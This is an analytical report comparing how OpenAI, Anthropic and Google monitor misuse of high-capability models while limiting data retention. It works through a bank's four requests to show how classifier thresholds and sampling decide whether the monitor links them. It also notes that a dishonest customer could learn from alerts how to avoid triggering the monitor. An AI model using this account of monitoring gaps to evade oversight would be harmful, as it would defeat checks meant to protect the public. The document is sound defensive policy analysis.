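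| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify | Related requests | Category and severity to OpenAI | The customer, from its own logs; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| EFS with customer storage | The customer | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | A rolling window of traffic | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers | The customer |

### Screening each request under ZDR

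With ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), the classifier scores each of the four requests as it arrives, the model answers, and OpenAI then discards the text. No score reaches 7, so nobody receives an alert. When the fourth request arrives, OpenAI has no earlier text to compare it with.

OpenAI could keep the scores under ZDR because it counts them as metadata. It could calculate the total of 14 from the four stored scores, but it couldn't tell from them that the requests formed a plan to rob one supplier. A busy tester could reach the same total with unrelated questions. In any case, OpenAI's ZDR safeguards didn't combine requests in August.

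If the supplier later reports a break-in, nobody could find out what the requests contained unless the bank had kept its own logs.

ZDR also allows some short-lived copies. When OpenAI caches a prompt to avoid processing the same text twice, encrypted intermediate results can stay on the machine for up to 24 hours. If a program requests a response in the background, OpenAI saves it for about ten minutes so the program can collect it. OpenAI's ZDR terms don't cover outside tools connected to the model, whose providers apply their own retention policies.

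### Modified Abuse Monitoring

Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) removes content from OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs as Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does, apart from rare cases involving images and files. Unlike ZDR, it lets customers use features that need OpenAI to save data, such as stored conversations.

Under MAM, the bank's four requests can still remain on OpenAI's servers. The Responses API, one of the main ways for software to call OpenAI's models, has a setting called "store", which ZDR forces off. Under MAM, OpenAI by default keeps the response data from an ordinary request for at least 30 days. The bank can prevent this by turning the setting off in its software, but if it misses one program, OpenAI will keep the response data from that program's requests.

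That record exists to run the feature, so customers shouldn't assume it helps catch misuse. The bank's ability to detect misuse is about the same as under ZDR, and it has an extra copy to protect.

### Private Safety Processing on the customer's storage

Private Safety Processing (PSP) adds a history that OpenAI's software can read. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, explains how records get into that history. Together with OpenAI's own description, it gives the following sequence:

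1. A classifier checks each interaction and refers some of them for further monitoring. A sampling rule selects others.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and answer of each selected interaction and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
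5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

The outcome in the bank's case depends largely on the first step, because the monitor can compare only the text that reaches the store. If the classifier referred every request scoring 3 or more, the store would receive the first, second and fourth requests. Their scores add up to 12, just enough for an alert.

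If the classifier referred only scores of 5 or more, it would send just the second request. The monitor would then reach 12 only if sampling selected both of the other requests needed to get there. With a sampling rate of 5%, the chance of that is 0.05², or 1 in 400. These thresholds are invented, but a customer can ask OpenAI for the real ones. An auditor who knows only that a project has PSP turned on can't tell how much history the monitor has.

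Storing only a selection of requests helps protect confidentiality. If the classifier referred 27 of the 480 requests that Aldermere's testers make by hand each day, and sampling took 5% of the rest, the system would store about 50 a day, or roughly a tenth of the total. However, these would probably include the most sensitive requests.

The customer must not set its storage to delete records before the 30 days are up. A dishonest administrator could still delete records by hand to hide evidence. OpenAI's index should reveal this, because it would point to records that no longer exist, but it can't restore the missing text.

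Once an alert arrives, the bank's security team can open the records, find the supplier's name and ask who sent the requests. If the bank had a valid letter from the supplier, it could choose to share the letter or the relevant text with OpenAI. OpenAI can't read the conversation to clear up a mistake, so a customer that answers slowly may face restrictions for longer.

The store is also too incomplete to replace the bank's own logs. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia notes that PSP is not a forensic record for businesses, and that OpenAI hasn't presented it as one. An investigator looking for everything the account asked that week would find only the interactions that the classifier referred or the sampling rule selected.

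### Private Retention on OpenAI's storage

Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, stores the history on OpenAI's infrastructure. Customers don't necessarily choose it, because OpenAI reserves the right to make certain models ineligible for ZDR or MAM for specific customers after written notice. If it does, it keeps those customers' content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs.

For one of the eligible services, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review, according to its documentation. The bank's four requests would therefore face much the same selection problem as with PSP on its own storage. OpenAI bars its staff from reviewing the records unless the law requires it. (Safety Retention, a separate arrangement, does allow human review of flagged content.) The bank would investigate an alert using its own logs.

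It is less clear who holds the keys. When OpenAI previewed PSP in August, it was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure. It promised that customers would control the keys and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Its current documentation describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted but doesn't specify who controls the keys. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI may be able to obtain readable text in some cases, though the exception could exist mainly for suspected child abuse images.

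Who can unlock the records affects what a court order could reach. If only the bank can, OpenAI could hand over encrypted files but not the four requests. If OpenAI's systems can unlock them without the bank, a promise that staff won't look gives much less protection. A customer that receives notice of a move to Private Retention should get the key arrangement confirmed in writing before sending more confidential work.

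A bank should also check which services its software uses. OpenAI lists 13 API endpoints as eligible for ZDR, some with limitations, but only three as eligible for Private Retention. Those three handle text conversations and decisions, so a bank that also uses OpenAI's models for live audio or creating images can't assume Private Retention covers those uses.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) appears to keep a fuller history than PSP. According to Anthropic, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. If the window holds all the bank's traffic, the monitor can compare all four requests, including the third, which scored only 2. The bank's store would then contain about 480 requests per working day instead of 50.

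When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case. The bank can collect the case from its cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses, so an analyst has to open the stored conversation to see the supplier's name. This separation also helps inside the bank, because a junior analyst can sort alerts without permission to read confidential work.

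According to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the bank's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. This works well if a thief or a lone employee sent the four requests. If the whole organisation had lied to get access, those responsible for the misuse would be the ones reporting back, and Anthropic would need evidence that doesn't depend on their honesty, such as metadata or a complaint from the supplier.

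Which company runs the monitor depends on where the bank buys access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stay within its environment. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keeps a copy after transferring the data to the customer's storage. A copy must therefore exist briefly before the transfer finishes, so a customer with strict rules should ask where it is held and what happens if the transfer fails.

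In September, Anthropic described customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. If so, a bank could move the records into its own cloud account without ruling out review by Anthropic's staff. Pogorelec describes the November beta as closed to staff at both Anthropic and the cloud companies, so the options may have changed. An auditor can determine whether staff can review a bank's records by checking each setting and the bank's agreement.

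Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing, and transferring out the records. Joining EFS shouldn't change the model's answers or how many requests the customer may send.

### Suspected child abuse images

OpenAI keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for a person to review, even under ZDR, MAM and Private Retention. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material, and OpenAI notes that other providers have the same duty.

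The exception could affect honest customers. A children's hospital might upload a clinical photograph that the classifier mistakes for abuse. An OpenAI reviewer could then see the patient's image, even though the hospital had chosen an arrangement in which OpenAI staff don't normally see content. The hospital should plan for this before uploading such photographs, for instance by removing identifying details or using software on its own machines.

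Anthropic didn't mention these images when it announced EFS. A hospital that joins should ask whether Anthropic's systems would keep a flagged image outside the hospital's storage, and who would review it.

### What customers can use now

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September 2026, according to Convective. OpenAI's documentation now includes both ZDR with PSP and Private Retention, and cites the implementation guide and a technical white paper. Some GPT-6 Cyber customers already need PSP. The customer-held keys that OpenAI promised for records on its own servers are less certain.

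The EFS beta is open to eligible customers. It works with Anthropic's developer platform, the Amazon cloud version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, was still to come. In September, Anthropic also listed Claude Code and the Claude Enterprise plan among the products it planned to cover, so customers who use those should confirm that the beta includes them.

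A customer's choice of cloud can limit which scheme it can use. PSP writes to Amazon or Microsoft storage, while the EFS beta uses Amazon or Google storage. A company that keeps all its records on Microsoft's cloud can set up PSP but would have to wait for EFS. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, so an employee who pastes the bank's secrets into a personal account gets none of its protections.

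### What control of an encryption key proves

Both schemes depend on a promise that software reads the text and staff don't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before either scheme launched, points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". The monitor has to decrypt the records to scan them, so a customer needs some way to check what happens to the text while it is readable.

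A cloud company's key service can hold a customer's key and encrypt or decrypt data on request without releasing the key. Under PSP with customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key isn't enough to decrypt a record, so someone who stole it and copied the bank's storage still couldn't read the four requests without the bank's key.

Anthropic offers a similar control for business customers' data in Claude generally. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes how the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and gives Anthropic access to it. According to Anthropic, the cloud company's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If Aldermere's log showed 50 decryptions on a normal day and 9,000 on a Sunday, the bank could ask why and withdraw access while it waited for an answer. Withdrawing access would also stop the monitor from reading the records.

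The log can't show what Anthropic's software did with the text after decrypting it. A program that checks the four requests for misuse and one that copies them to an employee's screen could both use the key in the same way. Customer keys also don't protect a prompt when it first arrives, because the main model has to read it to answer. A customer that holds the keys therefore still has to trust the provider's software, both when a prompt arrives and after stored text is decrypted.

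### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted and stops other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. An engineer with full control of the server could shut the enclave down but shouldn't be able to read the prompts inside.

Remote attestation lets a customer check which program an enclave is running. Aldermere could use it to control access to the four stored requests as follows:

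1. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program in it. Changing even one line of the program changes the fingerprint.
2. The bank's key service sends the enclave a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that the bank has approved.
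5. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to that enclave alone.

If someone added a function that sent prompts to an employee, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. This is much stronger than a contract that forbids staff from reading prompts, because the bank could enforce the contract only after discovering a breach.

The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute, the system it introduced in 2024 to run AI requests from its devices, so that outside researchers can inspect it. A misuse monitor is harder to publish, because attackers could study its rules. An independent auditor could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would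 then have to trust the auditor.

Updates create another difficulty because each one produces a new fingerprint. If a provider updated its detector every week and the bank took ten days to approve each version, the bank would always be running an old detector. If the bank approved updates automatically, the check would lose most of its value. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

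OpenAI is at least considering this approach. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, explores encryption, enclaves and attestation as ways to give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because the reviewer can't see the evidence, and incidents because engineers can't look inside the broken monitor they are repairing.

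| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own storage | Documented for ZDR with PSP | Part of the EFS beta |
| Customer-managed keys | Available with PSP on customer storage; announced for OpenAI's storage | Part of the EFS beta |
| Secure enclaves | Discussed in Tetali's talk; absent from the August announcement | Absent from the September announcement |
| Remote attestation | Discussed in Tetali's talk; absent from the August announcement | Absent from the September announcement |
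| Published independent audit of the design | None by early September | None by early September |

Tetali's talk is evidence of OpenAI's interest, but a customer can't rely on it as a description of PSP. Before using either scheme for its most sensitive work, a customer should ask the provider whether the monitor runs in an enclave, who approves its fingerprint, and whether the main model has the same protection. The last question matters because an attested monitor would protect the stored records but not the copy of each prompt on the machines that run the model. Gogia considers PSP's basic design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part, which fits this gap between what the companies promise and what customers can check.

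### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the bank encrypts the scores 3, 5, 2 and 4 and sends them to a provider. The provider can add the encrypted scores without learning any of them. When the bank decrypts the result, it gets 14.

Adding four numbers this way takes little computation. Producing the scores takes much more, because a classifier has to perform millions or billions of calculations on the text, and each one takes far longer on encrypted data, often by a factor of thousands or more. A provider might accept that delay for a small calculation once a day, but it makes the method a poor fit for checking long agent sessions as they happen.

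The result is encrypted too, and whoever holds the key decides whether anyone learns it. An honest bank can decrypt the total and investigate, but a dishonest customer would see that it had crossed the alert threshold and keep quiet. The provider and the customer could split the key so that they had to decrypt the result together, but the provider would still need a rule for customers who refuse to do so.

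Hiding the prompt from the provider's monitor also achieves little when the provider's main model processes the same prompt in plain text. Homomorphic encryption makes more sense when a separate company does the monitoring, or when several organisations want to add up their figures without showing them to each other.

### Clio and the analysis of trends

A provider can also study usage across many conversations at once. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. It drops groups that come from too few people. Analysts can then see that many users are asking for help with, say, debugging websites, without reading the conversations.

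Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The same approach would suit the distillation campaigns that sent variations of one prompt through hundreds of accounts.

It wouldn't help with the bank's four requests. They came from one account, so a system that drops small groups would remove them before an analyst saw them. They also concern different tasks, and grouping by topic might put the archive script with thousands of harmless scripts. Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more cases like this one, but describing a group with only one member would reveal that person's work.

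Enforcement has a similar drawback. To remove the spam accounts, Anthropic had to trace the group back to particular accounts, so the analysis was no longer anonymous. Clio's protections also depend on a model correctly leaving out private details. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, which groups conversations in a similar way but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person.

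### Why differential privacy hides the misuser

Differential privacy works by adding random noise to a result. A setting called epsilon, written ε, controls the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose a provider wants to publish how many approved accounts asked about a certain server. One user can change that count by at most 1. A standard method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and usually gives small numbers:

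noise scale = largest change one user can cause / ε = 1 / 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

An error of 2.8 hardly matters when the true count is 5,000, but when the true count is 1, the noise is bigger than the count, and the published figure might be 4 or −2. If the provider investigated whenever the figure exceeded 0.5, it would investigate 61% of the time when one account had asked about the server and 39% of the time when none had.

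No method of analysing the figure can avoid this problem. With ε at 0.5, changing one user's behaviour can make any given result at most e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times as likely. A detector built on such results with a false positive rate of 1% could therefore catch at most 1.65% of misused accounts. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, the first signal caught 90% of the misused ones at the same false positive rate. This limit is intended, because the protection is meant to keep anyone from learning what one person did.

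Counting requests instead of accounts requires much more noise. If one tester can send up to 80 requests a day, the noise scale rises to 80 / 0.5 = 160 and the standard deviation to about 226. Publishing a new count every day weakens the privacy guarantee. If the daily losses are simply added, 30 counts at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 15, so one person's behaviour could make a result more than three million times as likely.

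Differential privacy is better suited to publishing statistics about a monitor than to running one. A provider could use it to report how many approved accounts it suspended in a year and how many it restored. If there were 120 suspensions, adding noise of about 2.8 would keep the figure useful to customers while making it hard for anyone to work out whether a particular security team had been suspended.

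## Choosing between detailed logging and privacy-preserving controls

When someone asks for elevated permissions, a provider can keep detailed logs, use private monitoring such as PSP or EFS, keep only metadata while screening each request as it arrives, or refuse the permissions. The procedure below for choosing among these options combines the providers' rules with the research on detection, and is not any company's published policy.

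### Five questions, in order

1. How much harm could the permission enable? If the model keeps its standard safeguards, and getting around them would give an attacker little, metadata and per-request screening are enough. Otherwise, go on.
2. Does the customer have a real duty of confidentiality, meaning a law, contract or professional rule that forbids the provider's reviewers from reading the content? If not, choose detailed logging.
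3. Can a private monitor still detect misuse across requests? If not, the customer needs permission from whoever owns the secrets to allow detailed logging, or has to do without elevated access.
4. Can someone competent and independent of the suspect open the content? If neither the customer nor an outsider can supply such a person, the choice is again between permitted logging and no elevated access.
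5. Can the provider act on an alert alone? It needs a contractual right to restrict the account, reasonably accurate alerts, and a quick way to restore an honest customer. If it has all of these, choose private monitoring. If not, the customer needs permission for logging or has to do without.

Potential harm comes before confidentiality because a customer's need for it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. A duty of confidentiality can justify a different kind of monitoring, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a model that writes exploits.

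The potential harm from misuse depends on what the model can do and how much of that the user can access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" cybersecurity model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. A customer who gets fewer refusals may be able to misuse such a model this way just by asking, while an ordinary customer has to get past its safeguards first.

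The customer should be able to cite the clause that creates its duty. A general wish for privacy is a good reason to prefer private monitoring only if it detects misuse as well as detailed logging does.

A company can also ask these questions project by project, because OpenAI lets approved customers choose retention settings for each one. Aldermere Bank could accept default logging for a review of its own code and use ZDR with PSP for tests involving the payment company.

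A provider may still require more than the procedure suggests. Anthropic's 30-day default, for example, applies to every customer of Fable 5.2, including those who use it only to draft letters. Customers can then use the procedure to decide whether to seek an exception or use another model.

### Five cases

| Case | Answer | Changed fact | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm using a general model | Metadata only | It switches to a Covered Model | Private monitoring |
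| Hospital infection team | Detailed logging | It needs the provider's web search | Private monitoring |
| Bank's authorised attack team | Private monitoring | It may store records only on Google's cloud | Logging with the payment company's permission, or no elevated access |
| Biology laboratory | Private monitoring | Its only qualified reviewer joins the design team | Private monitoring with an outside reviewer, or no elevated access |
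| Independent security researcher | Detailed logging | A client's contract forbids it | No elevated access for that job |

The law firm summarises witness statements with an older general model that has standard safeguards. Someone who stole the firm's account would get little help beyond what they could get by opening their own. The firm has a strong duty to its clients, and a log would add little protection for anyone else, so ordinary ZDR is reasonable.

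If the firm switches to Fable 5.2, it should join EFS and keep the request history in its own storage. Anthropic considers that model dangerous enough to need such a history, and an account without one would attract attackers because nobody could connect their failed attempts.

The hospital's infection team wants a biology model with fewer refusals to study why viruses in some patients resist treatment. The team's prompts contain patient records, but the hospital's business associate agreement covers the model and allows safety reviewers to read them when necessary, so the duty doesn't rule out detailed logging. OpenAI lets customers who have its healthcare agreement process patient data through eligible parts of the API, even when it retains the data.

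The team's need for web search changes this. OpenAI's healthcare agreement excludes live internet searches, and it covers offline web search only when the API key comes from a ZDR project. The hospital would need ZDR for offline search, and PSP to give the monitor a history.

Aldermere's attack team uses a model rated Critical, and the payment company's letter limits who may see the results. PSP can compare the team's requests, and bank staff outside the team can open the records. After an alert, OpenAI can restrict GPT-6 Cyber while the testers continue ordinary work on a general model. Private monitoring therefore suits the bank, but its storage policy is an obstacle. PSP writes only to Amazon or Microsoft storage, so a bank that keeps all its records on Google's cloud has to change that policy, ask the payment company to permit logging, or test without GPT-6 Cyber.

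The biology laboratory is a 12-person company that designs viral shells for gene therapy. Its contract with a university names everyone who may see the results. Its biosafety officer takes no part in the design work but understands it well enough to review an alert. If she leaves and the head of design takes over her duties, an alert about the design team would go to the team's own manager. The laboratory could instead name an outside biosafety expert in the university contract.

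The provider could also reduce the risk by asking for a narrower permission. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes dividing sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own credential. For example, a user might need only an identity check for one category of biology but a biosafety certificate for another. A laboratory approved for work on viral shells wouldn't automatically get help with growing pathogens. When a classifier is unsure whether an answer belongs to a restricted category, the provider could turn on extra logging for that answer. This would store less than a full log, but the design is untested, and the extra logging would still need the university's permission.

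The independent researcher looks for flaws in open-source software and has no colleagues who could investigate an alert about her. She may want to keep a flaw secret until its maker fixes it, but no contract forbids the provider from seeing it. Detailed logging is a condition of her elevated access. She also has fewer alternatives than a company because, as The Next Web noted, zero data retention (ZDR) has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

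If a client hires her under a contract that forbids disclosure, she can't accept detailed logging for that job, and private monitoring would send her the alerts about herself. If the programme allows contractors, the client could solve this by adding her to its own approved team and having its security staff review her alerts.

### When a customer has to investigate itself

The main objection to private monitoring is that a provider may have to rely on the suspect to investigate. In CBINEWS' report, Gogia said that Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He pointed out that ZDR moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer instead of removing it. EFS has since brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

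How serious the problem is depends on who is misusing the model. An honest customer is well placed to catch a rogue employee because it can compare the conversation with staff records and test plans, interview colleagues and examine the employee's computer. It also has strong reasons to investigate, since the employee may be attacking its clients and could make it lose the approval. OpenAI's reviewers would have less evidence even if they could read every prompt.

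A dishonest organisation has the same evidence and an incentive to hide it. It can falsely report that an alert concerned an authorised test, or blame an employee who has left. Because PSP gives the customer the full alert, the organisation might also learn which requests trigger the monitor and adjust later requests to avoid it.

The number of misuse cases a provider can confirm depends on the mix of honest and dishonest customers. Suppose its monitor correctly detects 100 cases, 90 at honest customers and 10 by dishonest organisations. If honest customers confirm 90% of their cases and dishonest ones confirm none, the provider gets confirmation of 81. If the split were 50 and 50, it would get 45. The unconfirmed cases could also be the worst, because an organisation can put far more people and money into an attack than one employee can.

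Detailed logging doesn't fully solve this, since a dishonest firm can describe every target as its own. But a reviewer who can read the target's name can ask the owner whether they agreed to a test, which a provider can't do if it receives only a category and severity.

In his review of controls on AI use, Ansari found that the available controls were ready for use only if the organisation deploying the model cooperates. He rated none adequate against a highly capable state-level organisation. Privacy-preserving monitoring is therefore a reasonable defence against thieves and rogue employees at honest customers, but a provider needs something else when the customer is the attacker.

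### Vetting, outside reviewers and suspension

Stricter vetting would keep out some dishonest organisations. In the example with 90 and 10 cases, if it halved the dishonest organisations' 10 cases, there would be five fewer cases of serious misuse. Honest customers would still confirm 81 of the remaining 95 cases, so the confirmed share would rise from 81% to 85%. But vetting can't catch a firm that turns dishonest after a new owner buys it. It can also exclude honest applicants. Wybitul warns that some countries may lack the certificates a provider asks for, and suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get them.

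An outside reviewer would address the conflict of interest more directly. After a severe alert, a security firm or biosafety expert could read the relevant records, contact the target's owner and tell the provider only whether the work was authorised. The customer should get its clients' permission for this before any alert, because a reviewer they haven't approved could create the same breach as a reviewer at OpenAI.

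OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduces four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These assessors examine OpenAI's own systems, so they aren't a ready-made service for reviewing customers' alerts. Reviewers of customers would equally need rules on conflicts of interest and disputes, especially if the customer pays them.

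An outside reviewer still depends on the customer to open the records. A dishonest organisation could refuse, delay, or withdraw its encryption key, so the provider also needs the power to suspend an account without seeing its content.

PSP already gives OpenAI this power, and the customer can share content to appeal. This puts pressure on a dishonest organisation even if it destroys every record, but also on an honest one, which may have to choose between losing access and revealing a client's secrets.

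The accuracy of the alerts determines whether that pressure is fair. With the single detector described earlier, about 92% of the flagged accounts were legitimate, so suspending every flagged account would punish many honest customers for keeping a promise to their clients. With two independent signals, 41% were legitimate, which might justify returning an account to standard safeguards while the customer responds. The provider can also use metadata, such as a new network or an expired approval, to better estimate whether an account is legitimate without reading any content.

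These measures are stronger together. The provider could restrict elevated access after a severe alert and restore it once an outside reviewer confirms that the work was authorised. An honest customer would lose some time but wouldn't have to show its content to the provider. To regain access, a dishonest customer would have to deceive a reviewer who can read the records and contact the target.

### OpenAI's Safety Retention

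OpenAI can also restore human review. Under Safety Retention, it can make particular models ineligible for ZDR or MAM for a specific customer. OpenAI says it may do this if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity", and must notify the customer in writing in advance.

OpenAI may then keep content from those models that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies or the customer's agreement, and its staff may read that content. Retention otherwise stays the same. This is narrower than returning the customer to default logging, under which OpenAI may also log content from ordinary requests.

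Private Retention also requires written notice, but it has no comparable trigger, and staff cannot read the records unless the law requires a review. A customer that receives a notice should check which of the two arrangements it describes, because only one gives reviewers routine access to flagged work.

Advance notice is fair to honest customers because it gives a law firm, for example, time to pause confidential work, warn its clients or move to another model. But it could also tip off a dishonest organisation, which could stop its misuse before the review began. Safety Retention also can't recover ZDR requests made before OpenAI gave notice. Those would remain only in the customer's own records or PSP storage.

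Notifying the customer does much less damage when the threat is a rogue employee, because OpenAI can write to the customer's legal department and the employee may carry on without knowing that someone can now read flagged requests. The customer should therefore choose a contact outside the teams that use elevated permissions.

The clause leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion because it doesn't define "severe risk activity", set a minimum notice period, or state when the customer's previous arrangement resumes. An approved attack team's flagged content could include its most sensitive exploits, so before relying on ZDR, the team should ask whether a single alert can trigger Safety Retention and what evidence would end it.

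### Google's three levels of logging

Google Cloud sells models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its document *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets different rules for three groups of models. The rules also depend on whether the customer uses Google's standard online terms or has a separate contract called a Cloud Master Agreement.

| Models | What Google may log | Period and location | Who may read it |
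|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary models | Prompts, after classifiers detect suspicious activity | Up to 90 days, in the customer's chosen region | Authorised Google staff; customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff may read flagged prompts under the online terms, but not under a Master Agreement by default |
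| "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff may assess flagged prompts |

The Advanced AI group includes all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. It includes newer versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Elevated permission can therefore change the logging for a model with the same name. This fits the principle of starting with the harm a permission could enable.

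Gemini 4 Argon fits that principle less well. It is the permissive cybersecurity model in the table, yet a large company with a Master Agreement can use it with no human review by default, while a small firm on the online terms can face human review of the same work. Google may know its contract customers better, which would justify some difference, but a contract customer can still be dishonest or have employees who misuse the model.

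Google does some monitoring across requests for Argon. It analyses usage patterns and creates "anonymized shingles", short overlapping runs of text like those Corll used to find near-identical messages. These can help Google recognise a repeated request without a person reading the conversation.

Storing the logs in the customer's environment doesn't give the customer full control over them either. Customers can't encrypt Google's abuse-monitoring logs with their own keys in any of the three groups. A bank that needs to use its own keys should compare Google's arrangement with PSP and EFS before choosing a model.

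On Google's platform, each project needs separate approval to use OpenAI's flagship models with zero data retention (ZDR). According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google passes the request to OpenAI, and an approval for OpenAI's own API doesn't carry over. Turning off the API's "store" setting doesn't enable ZDR. After approval, the change can take 24 hours to reach all of Google's servers, and a banner on the model's page confirms that ZDR is active. Google still records metadata, such as the amount of text and the response time.

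Customers should also confirm where their logs are stored. Google Cloud states that Advanced AI logs stay in the region the customer chose, but according to its ZDR documentation, the default logs for OpenAI's flagship models are stored in the US. A European hospital should get written confirmation of which location applies before it sends patient data.

### The risk that providers compete by monitoring less

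According to early work on differential access, competing developers have a commercial reason to monitor less or keep records for less time, because users may prefer the developer that best protects their privacy. A provider that keeps fuller records could then lose customers to one that detects less misuse.

OpenAI's announcement in August showed how this pressure can arise. OpenAI pointed to recent models whose providers required customers to let them retain sensitive content, and presented PSP as a way to avoid that. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the move an "immediate competitive wedge" against Anthropic.

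Less than two weeks later, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable, almost three months before the EFS beta began. By Anthropic's own argument for keeping a history of requests, this temporarily weakened its monitoring of these customers. Competition may not have prompted the offer, because customers had also complained.

The same rivalry has also improved monitoring for some customers, since PSP adds cross-request monitoring to ZDR. So far, the companies have competed mainly on limiting what their staff can read, which doesn't necessarily limit what they can detect.

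Customers may struggle to tell how well each provider detects misuse, because they can compare retention periods in a contract but not how many planted attacks each provider's monitor caught. A provider could therefore cut its detection budget without losing sales, whereas adding a week of retention would draw objections from customers' lawyers. If providers published detection rates alongside their privacy terms, customers could at least see how much detection they were giving up.

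Some rules already prevent customers from avoiding monitoring by buying the same model from a more lenient cloud company. Anthropic applies its Covered Model policies on every platform that offers the model, and OpenAI decides on ZDR for its flagship models on Google Cloud. Customers can still switch to another developer's model, so preventing undercutting between developers would take a shared standard or regulation.

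### What a written agreement should settle

The agreement should state the chosen arrangement in terms both sides can check. The periods and deadlines in the last column, except PSP's 30-day expiry, are suggestions for Aldermere, and other customers may need different ones.

| Term | What to settle | Example for Aldermere |
|---|---|---|
| Fields stored | Which content, classifier labels and metadata each side keeps | The bank stores selected prompts, answers and tool calls; OpenAI keeps an index, labels and metadata |
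| Period | When each field expires, and what can extend it | Content expires after 30 days, or when an open investigation ends |
| Keys | Who holds them, and what happens if someone withdraws or loses one | Two bank employees must approve a withdrawal; OpenAI may restrict access while the key is unavailable |
| Alert contents | What the customer and the provider each see | The bank sees the user, time and record; OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity |
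| Response time | How quickly each side must act | The bank answers severe alerts within four hours, and OpenAI replies within another four |
| Emergency access | Who may open content, and how an honest team keeps working | An outside reviewer is on call; the bank keeps a general model during a review |
| Appeal | Who decides, on what evidence and by when | Someone who didn't order the restriction decides within two working days |

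A promise about content may not cover other records. OpenAI's regional storage option, for instance, applies to customer content but not to metadata such as account details and usage statistics. The agreement should therefore specify storage locations and deletion dates for metadata and classifier labels as well. The bank must also protect the records it now holds. Convective notes that a customer's own retention and access policies must cover the encrypted records PSP writes to the customer's storage.

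Encryption keys need careful management because a mistake can destroy evidence. OpenAI lets some ChatGPT and API customers encrypt their content with keys held in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key services. If a change to the keys makes a ChatGPT workspace inaccessible, OpenAI tells the customer to create a new one, because correcting the key settings won't recover the old data. A similar mistake with monitoring records could leave a suspended bank unable to prove its innocence. Both sides should test key recovery with harmless records before the first real alert.

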